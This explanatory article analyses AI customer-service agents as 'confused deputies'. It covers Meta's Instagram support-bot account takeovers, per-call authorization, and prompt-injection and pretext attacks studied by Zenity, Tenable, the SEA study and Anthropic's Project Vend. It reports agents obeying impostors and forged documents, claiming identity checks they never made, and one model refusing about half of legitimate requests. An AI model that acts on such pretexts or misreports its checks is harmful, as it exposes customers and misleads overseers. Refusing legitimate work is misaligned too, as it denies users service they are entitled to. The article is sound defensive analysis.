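Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that the attackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset people's credentials without verifying who was asking. Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, said that scams that used to target people now target agents. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the communications company Lumen, told Krebs that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and just as vulnerable to trickery.

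Meta rejects this. In its letter, it wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed the separate code that should have matched the email addresses. Stone said some internal checks had failed but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

The experts' explanation fits the video, in which a person asks a chatbot built to be helpful for something he has no right to, and gets it. It also explains why the attack involved a conversation at all. But that conversation contains hardly any persuasion. The attacker does not argue, flatter or apply pressure, and the chatbot does not resist. The published accounts describe a short request that worked. If success had depended on persuasion, some attempts should have failed, because a model's responses vary, and the hackers should have been trading better wordings.

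A missing check more easily explains why a plain request was enough. If the software behind the chatbot would send a reset link to any address, an attacker only had to provide one. This explanation also fits what happened with two-factor authentication, where the login system required a second proof regardless of what the chatbot had agreed to. The hackers reported no wording that got around that requirement.

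Meta has an interest in its version. In the first week of June, it launched a "business agent" that other companies can use to take bookings and complete transactions, and those companies would not want to hear that attackers had manipulated Meta's own support agent into giving away accounts. "Functioned as intended" is also an awkward defence, because it implies that Meta intended the tool to accept an email address from someone it had not authenticated and relied on other software to catch a false one. That design can be sensible, but only if someone makes sure the other software works. The other software failed to catch false addresses for at least 44 days, and Meta apparently did not notice.

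Brian Westnedge of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift gave Reuters a diagnosis closer to Meta's than to the other experts'. He called the incident "a foundational architecture failure" in which the model could take privileged actions "without privileged access controls". He and Meta disagree mainly about whether the control was absent or broken. Meta's promise to "fix the authentication check" suggests that one existed, though the effect on account owners would have been the same either way.

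Outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot was also at fault, because Meta has not published the support agent's system prompt, the descriptions of its tools, the faulty code or the attackers' conversations. The system prompt would be the most useful of these. If it prohibited accepting a new address from a locked-out user, then the model broke a rule and the software failed to stop it, so both sides are partly right. If it contained no such rule, the model followed its instructions and the attackers had no rule to talk it out of. Meta could also have tested its explanation by sending a false address directly to the reset software, without the chatbot. If the software had still sent a link, the attackers would not have needed to persuade the chatbot.

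Meta has also not said when the bug appeared, whether Instagram's ordinary password-reset form shared it, or whether the chatbot ever turned an attacker away. On the evidence so far, Meta's explanation of what broke is more convincing than the experts', though Meta has the most to lose.

### Whether it was prompt injection

The experts who spoke to Reuters called the attack prompt injection. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined that term in 2022, disagreed. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026), he wrote that the attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection. (He typed "prompt infection", evidently a slip.) He was shocked that Meta had connected a chatbot to its support system in a way that let it "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process".

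Under the narrow definition, Willison is right, because the attacker in the video does not try to replace the operator's instructions. The case differs in this respect from the one-dollar Chevrolet Tahoe, to which Khaleej Times compares it, because Chris Bakke gave that chatbot new instructions. The Instagram attacker asked for a service the tool was meant to provide and lied about whose account it was.

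The experts have a better case under OWASP's broader definition, which covers any unintended behaviour that a prompt produces in the model. Nobody at Meta intended to send strangers the means of resetting other people's passwords. But if the tool functioned as intended, the model behaved as Meta wanted and only the result was unintended, so even the broader definition may not apply. Whether it does depends, again, on the system prompt.

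The name a company gives the attack affects how it responds. A company that believes it has suffered a prompt injection will probably look for a filter that catches suspicious messages or a model that is harder to fool, but neither would have helped much against a polite request to link an email address. If the company believes its identity check is broken, it will repair the check, as Meta promised to do.

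Schneier, a well-known security expert, is more pessimistic than Willison. He thinks Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others and "they cannot be blocked as a class". He believes chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough to handle account recovery.

He posted this on June 4, the day before Meta wrote to Nebraska, so he judged the case without Meta's explanation. If that explanation is correct, a company can block at least one large group of tactics, because a program that compares the address in a request with the address on the account returns the same result however the request is worded. Schneier's warning applies much more strongly to a system that leaves the decision to the model. Willison gave more specific advice, against building a support bot that allows "one-shot account takeovers".

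Both objected to how much power the chatbot had. It could start a reset on accounts that the person in the chat had no right to access, which made it a confused deputy whether or not anyone had fooled the model.

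## When the chatbot has more authority than the person asking

Programs misused their authority in this way long before help desks used language models. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### A compiler that destroyed the billing records

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes in. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare about how people used the programming language. It kept these in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there.

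The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write his notes. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The notes replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered several fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could not block writing to every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not block writing to the system directory either, because some people were entitled to write there. Banning the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy also pointed out that the code for writing the notes was correct when it was written and "became wrong" only when the engineers gave the compiler its licence.

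Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence. It needed the customer's authority to write the notes and the licence to write the statistics, but it could not indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

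At Wren Lamps, the service account corresponds to the licence and the order number to the file name. When a stranger types Ruth's order number, the lookup tool passes it to the database. The database checks the permissions of the service account, which may read every order, so the stranger gets Ruth's address.

Wren's position is worse than Tymshare's in one respect, because the compiler copied the customer's file name exactly, whereas a model generates the values in a tool call and may generate different ones from the same conversation. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Deputy* that developers therefore cannot establish by testing that such a program will use its authority correctly. A hundred successful trials suggest that failures are rare but do not rule out one on the next trial.

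### The condition in symbols

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the confused deputy as a condition on a single action. Suppose the agent takes an action that reaches some resource, at the request of a user whom the system has authenticated. The agent is a confused deputy if

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

| Symbol | Meaning | At Wren Lamps |
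|---|---|---|
| s_user | The authenticated person who made the request | A stranger signed in to his own account |
| s_target | The resource that the action reaches | Ruth's order |
| s_agent | The agent, with its own permissions | The support agent, with its service account |
| R | The set of permitted pairs; if (x, y) is in R, then x may access or influence y | Wren's rules about who may see or change what |
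| ∈ and ∉ | "Is in" and "is not in" | |

An agent can have permission to use a resource that the user doesn't, and use it on the user's behalf. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permission when it should have used the employee's.

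The condition needs some adjustment to fit Wren. It applies to authenticated users, but anyone can open Wren's chat window without signing in. The simplest remedy is to treat an anonymous visitor as a user who is allowed to access only public pages. The condition also applies to whole resources, but Ruth is allowed to access her own order without being allowed a $400 refund on a $180 lamp. To cover that case, the target would have to be more specific, such as a refund of more than $180 on that order.

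Even this framework shows how easy it is to substitute authentication for authorization. Siu and colleagues class the salary case as a failure of "source authorization", but any authenticated user, including the employee, satisfies their formula for that property. The case does violate another property in their framework, data isolation, which requires that information move only between permitted pairs of places.

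### Limiting the tools and checking the calls

Wren can restrict its support agent by limiting which tools it has, which engineers call capability gating. It can also use per-call authorization, where software checks at every tool call that the person asking is allowed to cause that action with those values.

Suppose Ruth has signed in and asks for her money back. The model produces a call to the refund tool with an order number, an amount and a destination for the money. Two checks let the call through without using any information about Ruth. Wren's tool limits allow it because the agent is allowed to issue refunds, and a format check allows it because $180 is a number in the right field.

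Per-call authorization needs information from outside the model.

| Value | Where it comes from | What the software compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | The signed-in session | The customer on the order |
| Order number | The model, from the chat | The orders that this customer placed |
| Amount | The model, from the chat or an earlier lookup | The price in Wren's records |
| Destination | The model, from the chat | The card that paid for the order |
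| Delivery date | Wren's records | Today's date |

Ruth's refund passes. If the model enters $400, the amount fails. If Ruth types her neighbour's order number by mistake, the order number fails. If a stranger makes the same request from the home page, there is no session, so the software has no customer to compare with the order and can refuse the call or pass it to a human agent. The tool limits would have allowed all of these calls.

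Tool limits are still worth having. If Wren removes the tool that changes email addresses, nobody can get the support agent to change one. But Ruth can't change hers through the agent either. This is the weakness of tool limits in customer service, where the company wants the agent to do the same thing for some people and not for others.

The customer's identity has to reach the check without passing through the model. If the runtime puts "This customer is Ruth Adler" in the model's prompt and the model copies the name into the tool call, the check relies on a name the model wrote, and a stranger who claims to be Ruth may get the model to write it too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also advises developers to record authorization outside the prompt and never infer it from the conversation.

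The software also has to check the right party's permission. If Wren's database checked on every call whether the caller may read the order, the check would always pass, because the caller is the service account. Baig and colleagues tested a version of this mistake in software that many businesses share. The model specified which business's data to retrieve, and the tool correctly checked that the agent's credential covered that business. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, the models made 26 requests outside the proper scope, and the tool fulfilled all of them.

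*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces this idea to complete mediation, an older rule that software should check every access when it happens. A credential issued at the start of a conversation shows that the agent may use a tool, but Wren still has to decide whether the agent may use it for Ruth, on this order, for this amount.

### What three frameworks check by default

Most companies build their agents on a framework, a package of ready-made code that sends text to the model and runs the tools it calls. If the framework checked each call, companies would get the protection without having to think of it.

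In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026), an independent security researcher in Chile, examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read specific versions of the public code and traced what happens between the model's tool call and the tool's execution. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in a tool call and blocks the call if they are not allowed.

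LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the values have the right format, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same, and developers can add stricter checks to both, including approval by a person. Stripe's toolkit lets a company restrict which kinds of action an agent can take and what its access key can reach, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and payment that the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's own servers, which may check more than the public code does.

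To confirm his reading of the code, he built a mock merchant in LangChain and gave the framework a fixed tool call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, which LangChain ran. When he put his own per-call check, ScopeGate, in front of the tools, it blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's approved list. A companion test in LlamaIndex showed the same gap.

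The finding about defaults is narrow, and others can easily verify it because he names the exact versions. It does not show that any particular company's agent is unsafe, because the company may have added its own checks. He also did not report the gap as a vulnerability in the frameworks, which leave the decision about authorization to the developer. A developer who mistakes a list of permitted tools for an authorization system will not make that decision. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* later cited the audit as evidence that framework defaults lag behind research, but did not repeat the work.

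### How often the models attempted the forbidden action

How much a missing check matters depends on how often models make unauthorized calls, so Mellafe Zuvic also reports a companion experiment with 27 models. Each model received a task along with material that an attacker had tampered with, and the researcher recorded whether it tried to take an action that nobody had authorized. The tests ran in a sandbox, a closed test environment with fake payment systems, so the rates count attempts that could not cause real harm.

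The 12 cheaper models, the sort a company might choose for a busy chat window, attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average. The 15 flagship models, their makers' most capable, did so 18.9% of the time. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 98% of the time, while GLM-5.2 did so in 8.7% of trials and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Some flagships also had high rates. The study gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups. The cheaper models were selected for price and suitability, without evidence of which models companies actually use.

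Models attempted an action far more often when the attacker made it look like a necessary part of the user's task. In separate paired tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared requests framed this way with crude demands for the same action. The framing raised the rate of attempts from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large, and from zero to 57.1% for Gemma 3 12B.

Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, was an exception. Its rate rose from 32% to 52% in English, which could be due to chance, and fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish. Yet in a separate payment test, also in Spanish, it attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials. A model's rate can evidently be very low or very high depending on the scenario, which is a good reason not to treat 60.3% as a general property of cheap models. One person wrote all the scenarios for the paired tests, and each scenario lasted a single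 turn.

These figures also don't measure how often a customer could get an improper refund by asking. The attacker in the study hides instructions in a document, web page or email that the agent reads while working for someone else. At Wren, the agent is working for the stranger himself, so he doesn't need to disguise his message and could well succeed more often than the study's attacker.

ScopeGate refused all 48 bypass attempts in a prepared set and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could adjust. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the control test. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was not a valid number, so a check in ordinary software can have bugs too. Mellafe Zuvic designed both ScopeGate and the tests, and he claims only that it held against these attacks.

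ScopeGate compares the values in a call with lists and limits that the operator has set, so Wren would need to set them carefully. A fixed limit of $500 per refund would block larger refunds, but it would still let a stranger get $180 back on Ruth's lamp. To prevent that, Wren would have to fill the list of permitted orders from the signed-in session each time.

### Two test agents built with Copilot Studio

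The security company Zenity demonstrated the problem on a customer-service agent in 2025. Microsoft had published a video of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built with Copilot Studio. The agent read customers' emails, looked up their history and wrote to the consultant best placed to help. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the researchers attacked a simplified replica they had built. They connected it to a test database from Salesforce, so the attack exposed no real customers' records (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*).

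An outsider's emails made the replica send back its whole list of which representative handled which account and, later, dozens of full customer records. Nobody at the pretend company had to click on or approve anything.

The emails contained prompt injection. The replica had permission to read the database and to send email, and nothing checked whether the recipient should receive the records. Zenity Labs advises companies to specify which addresses can trigger an agent, but that would be awkward for customer service, since new customers write from addresses the company has never seen. Per-call authorization would suit customer service better. Software could have checked that the sender was entitled to the records being looked up, and that the outgoing email was going to one of the company's own representatives.

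Microsoft rated the flaw critical, issued a fix about two months after Zenity reported it in February 2025, and paid the researchers $8,000. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix mainly filters suspicious messages. If so, the agent's access to the database has not changed, and Zenity says that differently worded attacks can still work. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Despite its author's instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) called Zenity's "sobering reading".

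Mitchell also writes that more than 3,500 public agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks, but this probably overstates what Zenity found. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of Zenity's conference talk, claims only that the researchers found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, not that they tested them.

Tenable, another security company, built a travel-booking agent with the same product and filled it with invented customers and card numbers. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports that the agent disclosed other customers' reservations, including card details, and changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

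The builders had expected each customer to see only one reservation, because the reservation tool returned one record at a time. But the agent could run the tool repeatedly, and nothing checked that a reservation belonged to the person asking. Tenable obtained the records with "just a straightforward prompt". The price change did involve prompt injection, but it worked because the tool for editing a booking could edit every field, including the price. Customers need that tool to change travel dates, so Tenable recommends limiting which fields it can edit.

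Tenable gave its agent restrictive instructions, and Zenity gave its replica detailed ones, but in both tests the builders also gave the agent access to far more than those instructions required.

Copilot Studio asks users to sign in by default. According to Microsoft, the builder can turn this off so that anyone with the link can use the agent, and a security scan then warns of the risk before publication. A sign-in would give Tenable's agent an identity to check against the reservation, but a signed-in customer could still read a stranger's reservation until someone added that check.

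### Jailbreaks and ordinary bugs

A jailbreak gets a model to do something it should refuse for everyone. In Siu and colleagues' framework, the request falls outside the objectives that the agent may pursue at all. Their example is a researcher who asks for help making a biological weapon, which the agent should refuse even though the researcher has signed in.

In a confused deputy case, the request may be innocent when someone else makes it. Wren wants its support agent to tell Ruth where her lamp is going, but telling a stranger who asks the same question would breach her privacy. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore helps very little, because a delivery address isn't generally dangerous.

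Prompt injection and the confused deputy often occur together. Zenity used injected instructions to control the replica, and the replica's broad permissions determined how useful that control was. But either can occur without the other. Tenable got the reservations without injecting anything, and a prompt injection that makes Wren's chatbot write a rude poem uses no special authority.

A confused deputy differs less sharply from an ordinary software bug. A bug usually makes a program do something its developers did not intend, and they fix it by finding the faulty code. Hardy's compiler had no faulty line in that sense. It failed because it held two permissions and could not keep them apart. But a bug can create a confused deputy by disabling the check that kept the permissions apart, as Meta says happened at Instagram.

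People disagree about whether a confused deputy built on a language model can be fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that developers can fix the classical kind, but that language models are "inherently confusable" and companies can only reduce the risk. He is probably right about the model. But Hardy wanted the system around the compiler to require the right permission, rather than a compiler that was better at recognizing sensitive files. David C likewise recommends ordinary software that limits what the model's output can do. He also endorses a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Wren's support agent could read only public pages while it talked to an anonymous visitor.

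### A model that follows its instructions perfectly

Suppose Wren obtains a model that never breaks a rule in its system prompt, even when people flatter it, keep repeating a request or try to give it new instructions. It could still be a confused deputy, depending on its rules and the information it receives.

If the system prompt tells the model to look up any order when a customer supplies the number, the model will obey, and a stranger with Ruth's order number will get her address. Siu and colleagues conclude that following instructions "is not inherently secure". Baig and colleagues make a stronger claim about the systems they studied: "The system behaves exactly as specified, and the specification is the vulnerability."

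The concept of a confused deputy depends on a standard of who may do what that is separate from what the system allows. Most companies have such a standard even if no software enforces it, and Wren's staff would certainly say that a stranger has no right to Ruth's address. If Wren really wanted anyone with an order number to see the order, the stranger would have permission, the pair would be in R, and the condition for a confused deputy would be false. Wren would instead have a careless privacy policy.

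Wren's actual rule is better because it lets the model discuss an order only with the person who placed it. But the model can apply that rule only if it has a way to identify the person in the chat. If Ruth has not signed in, the model has only her claim to be Ruth, which a stranger could also make.

Perfect obedience could even make matters worse if the model treats the customer as someone to obey. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which mainly concerns agents that take requests from other agents, notes that models are generally not trained to question the user's authority. If Wren instructed its model to question everyone, a perfectly obedient model would refuse to discuss any order with a visitor who had not signed in. This would protect Ruth's address from the stranger, but it would also stop Ruth from finding out on the home page where her lamp was.

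## Claimed identities and false reasons

Suppose Ruth opens Wren's chat from the home page without signing in. She writes that she is Ruth Adler, that the account with the cracked lamp is hers, and that a human agent has already approved her refund. A stranger could type each of these three claims just as easily.

### Identity, control and approval

Wren would need different evidence for each claim.

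| Claim | Evidence Wren could ask for | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| She is Ruth Adler | A passport | Whether this account is hers, since other people share her name |
| She controls the account | The account's password | Whether she is Ruth or someone who has learned Ruth's password |
| A human agent approved the refund | A note in Wren's records | Whether the person in the chat is the customer in the note |

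A system can easily treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another, as Instagram's did when it treated access to a newly supplied email address as proof of control over the account.

Wren could make a similar mistake with a real approval. If a human agent approves Ruth's refund on Monday and a stranger mentions it on Tuesday, Wren can find the approval in the records. The stranger described the approval correctly, but Wren should still not send him the money. A true name may not be enough either, because Ruth's husband could show Wren his passport and the account would still be Ruth's.

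### How much an order number proves

If Ruth and a stranger send identical messages from the home page, the model receives identical input, so even a very capable model has no basis for treating them differently. An impostor may give himself away with a wrong detail, but a careful one can write what an ordinary customer would.

Companies therefore often ask for a shared fact, something that both the company and the customer know, such as a birth date or an order number. The value of a right answer depends on how likely an impostor is to have it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

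odds after = odds before × P(right answer | owner) / P(right answer | impostor)

The odds are the chance that the person owns the account divided by the chance that he is an impostor. P(right answer | owner) is the probability that an owner answers correctly.

Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who ask Wren to change an email address own the account, so the odds that a requester is the owner start at 99 to 1. Suppose also that owners can find their order number 90% of the time. If impostors have to guess and succeed once in a thousand tries, a correct order number raises the odds to 89,100 to 1. But an impostor who has seen the label on Ruth's parcel is right every time. Against him, a correct number lowers the odds slightly, to about 89 to 1, because Ruth may have thrown the box away.

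Asking for more facts adds little protection if they all come from the same place, and the label also shows Ruth's name and address. Ruth can't change her birth date after a leak, and many of her friends already know it. According to Meta, the Instagram intruders could have seen their victims' dates of birth, so a break-in at one company can give an attacker the right answers at another.

An order number may be enough to tell someone that a parcel will arrive on Thursday, but before Wren changes the email address on an account, it needs proof of identity that doesn't rely on what the person knows.

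### Five kinds of pretext

An impostor can't produce the normal evidence that an honest customer usually can, so his story has to explain why it is missing or why nobody needs it this time.

| Pretext | The story | What the story excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-out owner | He has lost his password or his old email address | He cannot sign in |
| Employee | He works for the company and is helping a customer or testing the system | He asks about an account that is not his |
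| Superior | He is a manager or speaks for one | The usual rule does not apply to him |
| Emergency | Someone is ill or stranded, or about to lose money | There is no time for the usual check |
| Earlier approval | Someone at the company has already agreed | The check has supposedly happened |

People combine these. Colin Fraser's claim to be a manager at the Chevrolet dealership made him both an employee and a superior.

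The claim to be a locked-out owner is the most difficult for a company to handle, because it is usually true. Account recovery exists for these people, and it stops working if the company treats them all as suspects. An emergency can also be real, but it only increases the harm of turning away someone honest and isn't evidence of who is asking. If Ruth's mother is in hospital, Wren has more reason to hurry, but that doesn't make it more likely that the person typing is Ruth.

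A claim of earlier approval should be the easiest to deal with, because software can check Wren's records for it. But the support agent might take the customer's word for it instead.

### Eleven models and an impostor

The best test of how models respond to pretexts used a personal assistant rather than a customer-service chatbot. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a model access to one person's simulated payment apps, messages and saved passwords, and told it to act for that person. An impostor, played by another model, GPT-5.4, then wrote to the assistant and changed tactics when it refused. In one task, the impostor posed as the user's mother, said his father was in the emergency room, and asked for $50 for parking and food before asking for larger amounts.

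The researchers worked with anti-fraud specialists to develop 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, from documented cases. An attack succeeds if the agent sends money without authorization or gives up credentials. The researchers also recorded how often the agent used its tools to check a suspicious claim, for example by calling the mother. In a second round, the impostor added prompt injection to his story, telling the agent to ignore the safety rules.

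These are the results for six of the 11 models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, Chinese | Same, with prompt injection | Attacks that succeeded, English | Suspicious claims checked, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 11.5% |
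| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 9.9% |

Impostors succeeded against every model, and on average in just over half of the Chinese attempts. Newer and larger models mostly did better, but even GPT-6 failed about one time in six.

The low rates are only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.4 also refused 45% of legitimate requests from real contacts in the researchers' tests. Extra safety instructions reduced the success rate of attacks on it in Chinese to 0.6%, but it then refused 55% of legitimate requests. Wren would soon lose customers if its support agent refused that many. Models at the other extreme, such as Qwen3-8B, carried out every legitimate request but checked very few of them first.

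Prompt injection made GPT-5.4 much more vulnerable but Claude Opus 4.6 less vulnerable. He and colleagues think the injected instructions made Opus more cautious. If they are right, a company can't assume that a model that has resisted prompt injection will also resist someone who merely lies.

Some agents also described checks they had never made, such as writing that they had called the police without using any tool to do so. Opus made 195 such claims across the 160 Chinese tasks, and GPT-6 made 54. At Wren, the equivalent would be a support agent that writes "I have verified your identity" when it has not. A human agent who read the transcript later might well believe it.

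The study has four difficulty levels. In the two easier ones, the impostor knows little about the victim, and the agent can reach the real family members, who deny the story. In the third, the impostor knows about medical records and recent payments, and nobody answers the agent's calls. In the fourth, accomplices answer and confirm the lie. Success rates rose sharply at the third level, which He and colleagues attribute to the agent having no way to check the story. That may be the main reason, but the impostor also gains a lot of private information at that level, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Their explanation also fits DeepSeek-v4 poorly, because it checked more claims than any other model and three-quarters of the attacks on it still succeeded.

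Comparisons between the languages need similar caution. In workplace scenarios, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English. The researchers see the gap as a sign of cultural differences in how people treat workplace authority, but they designed the tasks for each language separately, so the English tasks may have been harder to resist.

The closest match to customer service is a group of tasks in which the agent has its own spending allowance, as Wren's support agent has the shop's refund money. Nearly 70% of the losses in those tasks came out of the agent's allowance and the rest from the user. But a personal agent can ask its user about a strange request and can treat strangers with suspicion by default, whereas Wren's support agent exists to serve strangers and can ask only the customer whose identity is in question. Wren's agent may also have less to give away.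 The simulation has no multi-factor authentication or delayed payments, which would stop some of these attacks in real life.

### Whether a model can tell which claim is false

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, asked whether a model that senses something wrong can also tell what it is. They wrote 300 conversations between a renter and someone offering a home, 240 of them scams and 60 honest. In each scam, one of four things is wrong:

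- The contact is not who he says he is, or does not represent the company he names.
- The contact is a real person, or uses real details, but has no control over this particular home.
- Nothing has disproved the story, but there is too little evidence to rely on it.
- The contact and the home are fine, but the renter is to send the money or documents to the wrong place.

The first two correspond to claims about identity and account control. A stranger in Wren's chat usually presents the third problem, because Wren can't disprove anything he says.

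A model acts as the renter's adviser. At each step of the conversation, it advises the renter to continue, verify or stop, or gives a warning, and identifies what seems wrong. The messages are fixed, so the scammer cannot adapt.

None of the five models told a renter to go ahead with a harmful request, but Qwen2.5-7B never objected to anything. Llama 3.1-8B objected in 24.2% of the scams, GPT-4.1-mini in 50.0%, GPT-4o in 55.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.3%. Objecting more often did not always mean judging better, because Llama also objected to 31.7% of the honest conversations and GPT-4o to 20.0%. Claude objected to one of the 60 honest conversations.

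Both models were much worse at diagnosing a scam by a real person with real details but no right to the property than one that used a false identity. Claude objected to all 180 scams that did not depend on control of the home, and named the right problem at once in 179. In the 60 that did, it objected in 51 and named the right problem in 16. GPT-4o objected in 15 of those 60 and never named the right problem.

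Wren should worry about this result, because a stranger signed in to his own account can ask about Ruth's lamp without saying anything false about himself. Xu and colleagues wrote the conversations so that the evidence contradicted the false claim, so the models could have worked out the answer. In an anonymous chat, Wren's model may have no such evidence.

Still, the conversations were synthetic and about housing, and the models gave advice without controlling any money. Apart from Claude, the models were also old or small by the time of the study. The results support the idea that noticing a scam and understanding it are separate abilities more than they support any estimate of how often a current support agent would fail.

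### A shop run by a language model

In both studies, the impostors were software or fixed scripts. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) and the newspaper trial that followed it, real people talked to the chatbot.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had a version of the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. In the first phase, people mostly got things by asking. Anthropic reports that employees talked Claudius into providing many discount codes and giving away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. After an employee questioned why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

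For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and let Claudius always see what an item had cost and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius now had a boss too, a second agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions.

The shop began to make money. After Cash arrived as its boss, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic gives more of the credit to the procedures, and suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash.

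False claims still worked. While staff were voting on a name for the new boss, one employee claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this, though there was no evidence for it. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to give the job back to Cash.

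Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes what happened. The first version kept to its rules while only a few people were talking to it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, one of them used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared everything free for a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He told Claudius that it was breaking this rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

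It also bought and gave away a live fish and a PlayStation 5, which was supposedly for marketing. By then it had lost more than $1,000, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

The second version, with Cash in charge, refused price cuts for a while. Then Katherine Long, the journalist with the Soviet story, came back with a forged document about the company's purpose and fake minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted it and everything became free again.

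Barry and Long used their real identities as employees in their own workplace chat, so a stronger sign-in would have made no difference. Barry invented a rule, and Long invented a decision by people above the agent's boss. The agents needed a way to look up what the company had actually decided, but their only source was the employees asking for free snacks.

This also explains why a second agent was a weak safeguard. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and, as Anthropic acknowledges, shared many of its blind spots. Even a better model in Cash's position would have had to judge the minutes from the same forged text, whereas a human manager could have phoned a board member to check them.

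Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have gone wrong because the long conversations had filled its context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic gives its customers. The customers in both trials were also trying to break the system, with their employers' encouragement, and nobody counted the failed attempts. The trials therefore show which claims can work on such an agent, but not how often they would work on Wren's.

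### Impostors fool human agents too

None of this is new. People talk human agents into things all the time, and one particularly expensive case led to a lawsuit over a help desk.

Clorox, the household-products company, had paid the services company Cognizant to run its employee help desk for more than a decade. In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant in California, alleging that on August 11, 2023, a criminal phoned the help desk, posed as an employee and asked for a new password. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* goes through the complaint call by call.

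According to Clorox, the human agent asked the caller to connect to the company's private network. The caller said he did not have the password for that either, and the agent reset both passwords. He then said his multi-factor authentication was not working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls that day, he got passwords and authentication reset again, and got the phone number that received the employee's security codes changed. Clorox says nobody checked who he was. He allegedly used the first account to find an employee who worked in IT security, and got into that person's account the same way.

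Clorox says the attack cost it $380 million. It had to take its systems offline and process orders by hand, and its products became scarce in stores. The complaint includes three partial transcripts of the calls, according to Carrier Management (2025).

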